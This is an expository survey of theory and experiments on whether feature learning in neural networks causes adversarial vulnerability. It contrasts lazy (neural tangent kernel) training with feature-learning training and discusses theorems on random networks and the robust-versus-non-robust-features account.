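# Does feature learning cause adversarial vulnerability or only shape it?

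## Adversarial examples and the two regimes of training

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled the panda a gibbon. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that an image altered to fool one network often fools another with a different number of layers or different training data.

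Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial vulnerability. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training usually changes them so much that the network's hidden units come to respond to patterns specific to the task. Some researchers attribute the vulnerability to these learned features. But networks can also be vulnerable after a mathematically simpler kind of training, in which the features stay almost exactly as the random starting weights left them. Comparing the two regimes is therefore one way to investigate the cause.

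### Measuring vulnerability

Researchers commonly measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The same perturbation can look small in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and much larger in the $\ell_2$ norm. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, allowed each number to change by up to 8/255 of the pixel range, which is hard to see, but changing all 3,072 by that amount gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7.

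Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score $w\cdot x$ to show why the number of coordinates matters. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every coordinate of $x$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows in proportion to $n$, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves a version of this contrast for a simple model of high-dimensional data. Nearly every input has a perturbation of a given length that changes its classification, but the probability that a random perturbation of that length does so falls exponentially with the dimension.

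The critical radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that flips a model's prediction on a typical input. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, the exact $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2},$$

and the shortest route runs along $w$. (For $\ell_\infty$, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weights.) A network $f$ has no single $w$, but close to an input the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ plays the same part, so $|f(x)|/\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$ is a first estimate. *DeepFool* (2015) refines it by linearising the classifier again after each step. The ratio shows that a network can be fragile because its outputs are small or because its gradients are large. Multiplying all outputs by ten changes neither the predictions nor the radius.

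A radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the length of the inputs. Some papers scale every input to length 1 and others to length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. A perturbation of length $1/\sqrt d$ under the first convention has length 1 under the second.

Robust error turns the radius into a failure rate. With labels $y=\pm1$, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, define it for a budget $R$ as

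$$L_R=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,y f(x')\le 0\ \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_2\le R\,\big].$$

At $R=0$ this is the ordinary error rate, and it can only rise as $R$ grows.

Nobody can check every point within distance $R$ of an image, so attackers follow gradients. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, computes

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

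where $L$ is the training loss and $\theta$ the weights. On logistic regression, a linear model with no hidden units, this is the worst possible $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, not an approximation to it. Their logistic regression told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and the attack raised that to 99% at $\epsilon=0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps with a smaller step size. If a step takes the perturbation outside the budget, PGD replaces it with the nearest allowed one. Any attack gives only a lower bound on robust error, since a better attack might succeed where it failed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence,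 though not proof, that PGD rarely misses a much worse perturbation that gradient methods could find.

Clean training minimises the loss on unperturbed data. Adversarial training minimises the loss on inputs that an attack has perturbed against the current weights, which Mądry and colleagues write as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

with $S$ the set of allowed perturbations. It helps a good deal without solving the problem. In the 2014 experiments, it cut a network's error on one-step attacks against handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues, training against PGD, reached over 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that the hidden weights of the adversarially trained network looked more localised and easier to interpret, an observation that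 the later theory of feature purification set out to explain.

### The lazy regime

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ for its random starting weights. If training moves the weights only a little, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The first term is the initial function, what the network computes before any training. The second is linear in the change of the weights. Its coefficients are the gradient at $\theta_0$, which depends on the input but does not change during training, so it amounts to a fixed list of features, one per weight. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named the regime in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They stress that the approximation is linear in the weights but generally not in $x$, so a lazy network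 can still have a curved decision boundary.

Gradient descent on this linear model depends on the features only through their inner products. These define the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

It measures how similar two inputs are for the purposes of training. A small weight update that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$, in proportion to $\Theta(x,x')$. With squared loss, training inputs $X$, labels $Y$ and learning rate $\eta$, the output at any point therefore changes at the rate

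$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big).$$

Since $\Theta$ is constant, the equation has a closed solution. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give it in a form equivalent to

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta(X,X)t}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

As $t$ grows the exponential dies away, and what remains is

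$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

This is the initial function plus kernel regression, a much older method that predicts by weighting the training labels according to similarity. With a single training point $x_1$ and a zero initial function, it reduces to $y_1\,\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$, which is the label scaled by how similar the new input is to the old one. On the training points the formula returns exactly $Y$, including any noise in the labels, so a lazy network trained to the end interpolates its data. Because of the exponential, the network first fits label patterns that match the kernel's large eigenvalues, and stopping early leaves the rest partly unfitted.

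Training cancels the random initial function $f_0$ at the training points but generally leaves some of it elsewhere. To study the kernel alone, researchers can subtract $f_0$ from the output, or start with two identical copies of the network and use the difference of their outputs, which is initially zero. Chizat and colleagues used both methods, in different experiments, and *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) uses the paired version. Results about lazy networks may differ depending on whether this random offset is removed.

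The weights of a wide network can stay close to where they began because small changes to many units add up to a large change in the output. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, and let the output be $1/\sqrt m$ times the signed sum of their activations. For an input of length 1, move each active unit's weight vector by a distance $c/\sqrt m$ in the direction that most helps the output. Each active unit's contribution changes by only $c/m$, but about half of the $m$ units are active, so the output changes by about $c/2$. With 10,000 units, this takes a move of only $c/100$ per active unit. Such small moves switch hardly any units on or off, so the gradients scarcely change and the linear approximation stays good. Lee and colleagues tested this on networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of digits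 for about 131,000 steps. As the width grew, the relative change in the kernel shrank at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, and in practice closer to one over the width.

### What takes a network out of it

Width alone does not make a network lazy. If we replace the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in the example with $1/m$, each active unit must move by a distance $c$ to produce the same change in output, however wide the network is. The hidden weights then have to change substantially, which puts the network in the feature-learning, or rich, regime.

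More generally, Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large enough factor $\alpha$, because weight changes of order $1/\alpha$ then suffice to fit the data. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied $\alpha$ over eleven orders of magnitude and found the boundary between the regimes at an $\alpha$ of about one over the square root of the width, as the example above would suggest. For wide networks that satisfy some reasonable conditions on stable training, Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a single parameter, "richness", that determines how much the hidden representations change per update. At finite width the transition between the lazy and rich regimes is smooth, so a real network can be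 anywhere between them.

Initialisation also affects which regime a network trains in. Larger starting weights push it towards the lazy regime, provided that the initial output stays bounded. *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that the balance between layers can move a network between the regimes even when the overall scale is small. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites earlier work for another factor, the effective rank of the starting weights.

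The learning rate matters because the linear description holds only for small enough steps. Lee and colleagues prove that a wide network tracks its linearised version below a critical learning rate. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) often saw the loss rise sharply before falling when the learning rate was above the stable range. They divided the output by a richness parameter $\gamma$ and found that the best learning rate grows as $\gamma^2$ in the lazy regime but as $\gamma^{2/L}$ in the very rich one, for a network with $L$ layers of weights. An experiment that changes the output scale but not the learning rate may therefore compare a well-trained network with a badly trained one. Their vision transformers also reached the lazy limit, so the regime is not limited to small, older networks.

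To see how far a given network has left the lazy regime, one can recompute the tangent kernel during training and compare it with the kernel at the start. Tsilivis and Kempe use the distance

$$d(\Theta_i,\Theta_j)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_i\Theta_j^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_i\Theta_i^{\top})}\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_j\Theta_j^{\top})}}.$$

The distance between two kernels is zero when one is a rescaled copy of the other, so it measures rotation but not growth, which is tracked separately. A large distance shows that the features have changed, but not what they changed into. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that classifying training as lazy or rich leaves out much of what happens to the representations.

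Clean accuracy also differs between the regimes, which complicates comparisons of robustness. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues got 91.0% accuracy from a standard wide ResNet (a type of convolutional network) and 56.7% from its linearised counterpart. In contrast, the fully connected networks of Geiger and colleagues mostly did better in the lazy regime. A difference in robust error between the regimes may therefore partly be a difference in ordinary error.

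### Three meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has at least three meanings in this debate, and some apparent disagreements come from switching between them.

The word "feature" can mean a direction in the data, a pattern $v$ for which $v\cdot x$ helps predict the label. Tsilivis and Kempe, adapting earlier work, widen this to any function of the input. They call a function useful if its sign predicts the label better than guessing the most common class, and robust if it keeps some of its accuracy when an attacker perturbs the input. Features in this sense exist in the data whether or not any network uses them.

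"Feature" can also mean a hidden unit's weight vector. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), a study of maliciously altered training data, uses a single unit that responds quadratically to $u\cdot x$, and calls $u$ the feature direction. In this sense, feature learning occurs when $u$ adapts to the data, but not when $u$ stays frozen and training fits only what comes after it.

Finally, a feature can be an eigenfunction of a kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe decompose the kernel matrix on the training data as $\Theta(X,X)=\sum_i\lambda_i v_i v_i^{\top}$ and define

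$$f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i v_i^{\top}Y.$$

These functions sum to the trained kernel machine's prediction when the initial function is set to zero. Each is a function of the input, so one can test it for usefulness and robustness like any other.

A lazy network's weight vectors barely move and its kernel's eigenfunctions are fixed, but the labels still determine how much each eigenfunction contributes. Such a network can rely heavily on non-robust features of the data without doing any feature learning. Below, "feature learning" means a substantial change in the hidden weights that also changes the kernel.

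### Three questions in one

"Does feature learning cause adversarial vulnerability?" could be asking any of three things, each open to a separate test.

Lazy-regime theorists argue that feature learning is not necessary for vulnerability, and feature-based theories do not require it to be. In principle, one vulnerable lazy network is enough to show this, and Wang and colleagues proved that one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ flips the predictions of lazy networks. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) adds lower bounds on the fragility of kernel models that fit their training data too closely. Fixed kernels are not all equally fragile, however. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), robust accuracy under PGD varied with the kernel's length scale, the distance over which inputs count as similar. These results also do not show that ordinary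 networks fail for the same reason as lazy ones.

The theories of dense mixtures, feature averaging and superposition imply that feature learning can be sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, each through a different mechanism. The lazy-network results leave the question open. A convincing test needs a task on which a robust network exists but feature learning leads to a fragile one. It also has to rule out the random starting weights and label noise as the cause. Even if feature learning is sufficient, it may not be necessary, because vulnerability can have more than one cause.

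Both camps have reason to think feature learning changes the size and direction of the perturbations that succeed, but they differ on whether learned features make the critical radius larger or smaller. Wang and colleagues, whose theorem is about lazy networks, found in experiments that robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from their starting values. The theories that blame learned features predict the opposite for clean training, at least on the data they cover, and they predict that successful perturbations will point along the features the network has learned. The kind of feature a model stores may matter more than whether it learned any. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), for example, dense Hopfield networks, a model of associative memory, are much more robust when they store prototypes of whole examples than when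 they store separate features.

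## Why networks are vulnerable without learning features

A small perturbation can flip the output of a network with random weights, even though the network has learned no features. Lazy training barely changes those weights, so it may leave the network vulnerable. The argument that vulnerability comes before feature learning is based on these two points and starts with a calculation about a linear classifier.

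### Why random weights are fragile in high dimensions

Let the input $x$ have length 1, and draw the $d$ weights of $f(x)=w\cdot x$ independently from a standard normal distribution. The output is then also a standard normal number, so its size is about 1 in any dimension. The gradient with respect to the input is $w$ itself. Its length is about $\sqrt d$, because the squares of the $d$ weights add up to about $d$. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is therefore

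$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

MNIST's images of handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, so $d=784$ and $\sqrt d=28$. Half of all standard normal numbers have an absolute value below 0.67, so in half of all draws, a step of less than $0.67/28$, or 2.4% of the input's length, flips the prediction.

In high dimensions, a randomly drawn $w$ is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given input $x$, so the boundary, which is perpendicular to $w$, passes close to $x$. If $w$ pointed along $x$, the boundary would be at distance 1 from $x$. So the model is fragile here because its weights are unrelated to the input, not simply because it is linear.

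The one-hidden-layer ReLU network introduced earlier behaves similarly when its weights and signs are random. The random signs make most of the units' contributions cancel, leaving an output of about 0.7. The gradient is $1/\sqrt m$ times the signed sum of the active units' weight vectors, and its length is about $\sqrt{d/2}$. The ratio of the output to the gradient's length is again about $1/\sqrt d$.

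A gradient only describes the function close to $x$, so the argument also requires the gradient to stay roughly the same over the whole step. It does, because a step of length $1/\sqrt d$ changes the input to a typical unit, $w_s\cdot x$, by only about $1/\sqrt d$. That input is usually about 1 in size, so few units are close enough to zero to switch on or off.

### Theorems on untrained networks

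*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) turned this argument into a theorem about deep networks with random weights, where each layer is much narrower than the one before. The attack is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. For any fixed input $x$, with probability approaching 1 as the layers grow, it flips the sign of the output along a path of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on the narrowing layers. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to few can still reach every output direction without the columns for inactive units. The gradient therefore stays above a fixed size throughout a ball around the input, so following it must eventually change the sign.

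Daniely and Shacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs. Earlier work had shown that some data makes vulnerability unavoidable. When points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, every classifier that assigns a reasonable share of inputs to each class has adversarial examples. Their theorem also applies to tasks on which some other classifier would be robust, so on those tasks the vulnerability must come from the network.

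They also ran a small experiment on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. With the images scaled to length 28, gradient descent found adversarial examples for most of 1,000 images at a distance of a few units, while the theory predicts about 1. The theorem covers only untrained networks, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to fool a random network with a single hidden layer. If inputs have length $\sqrt d$, the output and its gradient are both of constant size, and for smooth activations the curvature is only about $1/\sqrt d$. The function is therefore almost linear over distances much smaller than $\sqrt d$, and an attacker only has to move a distance of about 1. In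 their experiments, a step along the gradient flipped the classification of every input once the dimension and the width were both above 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but reaching 100% took larger dimensions and widths.

An attacker does not need the gradient to fool a ReLU network. Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof also works for a step along $\sum_s a_s w_s$, where $a_s$ is the sign of unit $s$ in the output. This direction does not depend on the input, so a single "universal" direction works for nearly all inputs. Researchers had already found universal perturbations for trained image classifiers.

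Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any constant depth. They also found that it does not extend to all depths. When a random network has at least $d^3$ layers, all of the same suitably large width, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is almost constant over the whole sphere of inputs. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but its output also does not distinguish between any two inputs.

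These proofs all put an upper limit on width, so they left open whether extremely wide networks are safer. This matters because the kernel description is exact in the limit of infinite width. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit by showing that the function is nearly linear only along the gradient, which is easier than showing it for every direction at once. Their result also covers the Gaussian processes that random networks approach as they widen.

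The most recent extension is to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples exist within a relative distance of about $1/\sqrt d$, but gave no algorithm for finding them. Here $d$ is the number of channels at each position, which is only three for a colour photograph, so the guarantee is weak for ordinary images. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) concerns the sensitivity of random networks in norms other than $\ell_2$.

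| Result | Depth | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shacham | constant | each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | ReLU: from about $d\log^2 d$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$; smooth activations: less than exponential in $d$ | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | constant | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step |
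| Montanari and Wu | one or more hidden layers | no upper limit | one gradient step |
| Daniely | constant for ReLU | no upper limit; channels must outnumber the logarithm of the input size | none given |

### Every network close to its starting weights

An untrained network does nothing useful, and the sign of its output is arbitrary. Training might move the boundary away from the data, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Wang and colleagues settled a large part of this question for lazy training. They study networks with one hidden layer,

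$$f(x;a,W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}a_s\max(0,\,w_s\cdot x),$$

on inputs of length 1. The signs $a_s=\pm1$ are random and stay fixed. The hidden weights start at standard normal values $w_{s,0}$, and training may change them. Wang and colleagues define the lazy regime as the set of all networks in which every hidden weight vector stays close to its start:

$$\|w_s-w_{s,0}\|_2\le\frac{C_0}{\sqrt m}\quad\text{for every unit } s.$$

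This set is called the lazy ball. With $d=784$, $m=1{,}000$ and $C_0=10$, values from their experiments, a starting weight vector has length about 28 and may move by up to $10/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.32$, or 1.1% of its length. Together, these small moves can still change the output on a given image by about 5, compared with a typical starting value of 0.7, so the ball leaves plenty of room for fitting labels.

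Their main theorem fixes an input $x$ and a failure probability $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the random start, the single gradient step $\delta=\eta\nabla_x f(x)$, taken in the direction that reduces the size of the output, flips the prediction of every network in the ball at once, provided that

$$|\eta|=\frac{C_2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\{d^{2.4},\,C_3\log(1/\gamma)\}\le m\le C_4\exp(d^{0.24}).$$

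The constants do not depend on $d$ or $m$. The length of the step is $C_2/\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$, which is of order $1/\sqrt d$.

The theorem applies to trained networks because it covers every network in the ball at once. After the random initialization is fixed, the result holds for any weights that training reaches inside the ball, whatever the algorithm, loss function or labels. This includes weights reached by adversarial training.

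#### The three bounds in the proof

Suppose that $f(x)$ is positive. Write $G$ for the length of the gradient at $x$, and $D$ for the largest amount by which the gradient changes within the length of the step. Then

$$f(x+\delta)\le f(x)-|\eta|G^2+|\eta|GD=f(x)-C_2\Big(1-\frac{D}{G}\Big).$$

If $D$ is small compared with $G$, choosing a constant $C_2$ somewhat larger than $f(x)$ makes the right-hand side negative. The proof therefore has to show that the output is bounded and that the gradient is large and changes little over the step.

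The output is the easiest quantity to bound. It starts at order 1, and moving each of the $m$ weight vectors by up to $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes it by at most $C_0$. The theorem does not cover movements larger than order $1/\sqrt m$ because this bound would then grow with the width.

The gradient has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$ at the start, and training could shorten it by shifting the weight vectors or by switching units on or off. Shifting the weights removes at most $C_0$. Switching units could remove more, but a unit can switch at input $x$ only if its starting value $w_{s,0}\cdot x$ is within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero. Since these values are standard normal, at most on the order of $C_0\sqrt m$ units can switch, and their effect on the gradient is about $\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{C_0}/m^{1/4}$. This becomes negligible next to $\sqrt d$ as the network widens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient's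 length is at least $\sqrt d/4$ everywhere in the ball.

The proof first bounds the change in the gradient for one fixed perturbation. It then covers the set of possible perturbations with a fine grid and bounds the change between grid points. Wider networks require a finer grid, and the proof can control the whole grid at once only for widths between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For these widths, the change in the gradient is much smaller than $\sqrt d$.

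#### What the numbers give for real images

These results give no guarantee at the size of MNIST. With $d=784$, $m=1{,}000$ and $C_0=10$, up to about 250 of the 1,000 units could change state on a given image. Even without the terms that allow for an unlucky random draw, the lower bound on the gradient is about $19.8-10-15.7=-5.9$.

The width window is even further from practice. For $d=784$, the lower end is $784^{2.4}\approx8.8$ million units and the upper end, with its constant set to 1, is $\exp(784^{0.24})\approx141$, so no width satisfies both. With that constant, the window opens only at around three million input coordinates, where it requires more than $10^{15}$ hidden units. The upper end is probably an artifact of the proof, since Montanari and Wu needed no upper limit on width for untrained networks, and Bubeck and colleagues say that a small change to their own proof would raise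 the exponent from 0.24 to anything below 0.5. Even without an upper end, the lower end would still be a problem. The theorem describes what happens as dimension and width grow together, and experiments would have to show whether it tells us anything about networks of ordinary size.

#### The corollary on robust error

The theorem concerns one input at a time, but Wang and colleagues use it to derive a result about whole datasets. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, and a budget of about $1/\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors, every network in the ball has a robust error of at least 0.9, with probability at least $1-10\gamma$ over the random start. This follows because, averaged over random starts, the attack fails on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, so the chance that it fails on more than a tenth of them is at most $10\gamma$.

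This holds regardless of clean accuracy, so a network in the ball can classify every unperturbed input correctly and still have a robust error above 0.9. Earlier work on lazy adversarial training by Gao and colleagues (2019) assumed that the lazy regime contains a robust network, and the corollary casts doubt on that assumption.

The theorem also covers some networks outside the ball. Multiplying all the hidden weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the theorem holds for any network that such a rescaling would bring into the ball. The weights of such a network may be far from their starting values, as long as they keep roughly the same directions and relative sizes.

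### The experiments on zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with 12,665 for training and 2,115 for testing. They shrank the images to vary $d$ between 25 and 784.

The experiments on clean training used networks of width 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and training stopped as soon as any weight vector left the ball. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped each prediction shrank as $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the length of the input, and the gradient grew as $\sqrt d$, both as predicted. The pattern held at all three widths, even though they were far below the theorem's minimum width for the larger images. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates well outside the range in which anyone has proved it.

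Raising $C_0$ from 10 to 40 at width 100,000 increased the perturbation needed to flip a prediction. The researchers suggest that moving further from initialization may make networks more robust. But a larger ball also meant that a network could train for longer before it had to stop, so longer training could have contributed to the increase.

Adversarial training is a harder test. Wang and colleagues trained against PGD attacks and, after each update, moved any weight vector that had left the ball back to its edge. With $m=1{,}000$ and $C_0=10$, the networks withstood perturbations up to about $5/\sqrt d$, but robust accuracy dropped to zero just beyond that. For full-size images the threshold is $5/28\approx0.18$, or 18% of the length of the image vector. This is about seven times the median distance for a random linear classifier, so the constant in front of $1/\sqrt d$ can differ a lot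 between networks even when the scaling is the same.

They then fixed the budget at 0.2 for full-size images and varied both the width and the radius of the ball. Robust accuracy was close to zero when weight vectors could move by clearly less than $25/\sqrt m$. Slightly above that radius, adversarial training produced networks that withstood PGD completely. At $m=1{,}000$ the critical radius is $25/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.79$. This is under 3% of a weight vector's starting length, but a unit's input is typically only about 1 in size, so a move of 0.79 could switch up to 57% of the units on a given image, compared with 25% for a move of 0.32. The assumption that few units switch therefore no longer holds at the larger radius.

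The experiment does not establish that the jump at $25/\sqrt m$ is where feature learning starts to protect the network. A budget of 0.2 is only slightly above the 0.18 at which the networks in the smaller ball failed, so those in the larger ball may just have had a somewhat larger critical radius. The theorem also allows for this. $C_2$ has to exceed the output, which can grow with $C_0$, so a larger ball may require a longer step even when the network is still lazy.

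### How far the argument reaches

The theorem covers networks with one trained hidden layer, and the experiments cover one very easy task. Wang and colleagues argue that an easy task strengthens their case, because a worst-case bound should be pessimistic there, yet it still described the results well. That argument is fair for the size of the perturbation, but it applies less to harder data such as CIFAR-10, where lazy networks can do badly even on unperturbed images.

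The argument also does not easily explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Two networks with independent random initial weights start with nearly perpendicular gradients, so a perturbation along one network's gradient hardly changes the other's output. Universal directions do not explain it either, since they depend on one network's random weights. If trained networks share adversarial examples, the cause must involve something they have in common, and the data is the obvious candidate.

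The proof also relies on the random initial weights for its large gradient, so it does not show whether a lazy network would still be vulnerable with its initial function removed.

For these reasons, the theorem does not support every conclusion drawn from it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, takes it to imply that robustness may be incompatible with lazy training in general. That broad reading is hard to reconcile with a result by Hou and colleagues. They prove that in regression with a fixed number of input dimensions, the error under attack of infinitely wide lazy networks whose training is stopped early shrinks at the best possible rate as the amount of data grows. On image and tabular data, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports that kernel methods lose accuracy more gradually under attack than neural networks do.

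## Robust and non-robust features inside a fixed kernel

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples shared across models to the training data. They argue that ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the label well on new images, even though people do not notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. Training for accuracy alone does not penalize a classifier for using these patterns, and attackers exploit its reliance on them.

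Ilyas and colleagues worked with deep networks that learn their own features. Tsilivis and Kempe later found the same kind of pattern in tangent kernels that never change during training.

### Useful features and robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With labels $y=\pm1$, it is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

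$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]\ge\rho,$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if its correlation with the label survives the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even at $\gamma=0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average. Tsilivis and Kempe use accuracy instead of correlation, which lets them handle more than two classes.

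*Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira et al., 2023) gives an example from earlier work. One input coordinate equals the label $y=\pm1$ 90% of the time. Each of $d$ other coordinates equals $10y/\sqrt d$ plus standard normal noise. With $d=10{,}000$, each of these has a mean of $\pm0.1$ and a standard deviation of 1, so it predicts the label correctly only 54% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it almost always predicts the label correctly. But an attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against the label flips the sign of this average, while the first coordinate only moves from 1 to 0.8. A linear classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average and be vulnerable, even though it has no hidden features to learn.

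### Evidence that trained networks use them

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to a person. They perturbed each training image slightly until an already trained classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the targets at random and 43.7% when a fixed rule determined the target from the original class, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data.

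The lower figure is the stronger evidence because a fixed rule consistently pairs an image's visible content with the wrong class, so a network that learned from that content would do badly on the test. With random targets, the perturbations may add faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to such traces.

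In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. Clean training on these new images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on ordinary test images. When they matched the responses of a cleanly trained network instead, the resulting network had almost no robustness. Whether clean training produces a fragile network therefore depends partly on the data.

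However, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that the definition also covers mixtures of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that such mixtures cannot explain the fixed-rule result, because the perturbation would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

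Adversarial examples can also arise without non-robust features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that do not transfer between models and contain no features another network can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate category. The perturbations that fool an untrained network are presumably also adversarial bugs, since random weights contain no information about the data.

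### An attack that needs no trained network

The closed-form solution for lazy training makes it possible to compute attacks directly. With the initial function removed, only the factor $\Theta(x,X)$ in that solution depends on $x$, so the gradient with respect to the input after training time $t$ is

$$\nabla_x f_t(x)=\nabla_x\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta(X,X)t}\big)Y.$$

Tsilivis and Kempe convert the output to a probability and use the standard cross-entropy loss. The gradient of the loss is then $\nabla_x f_t(x)$ multiplied by a number whose sign is always opposite to $y$, and the fast gradient sign attack becomes

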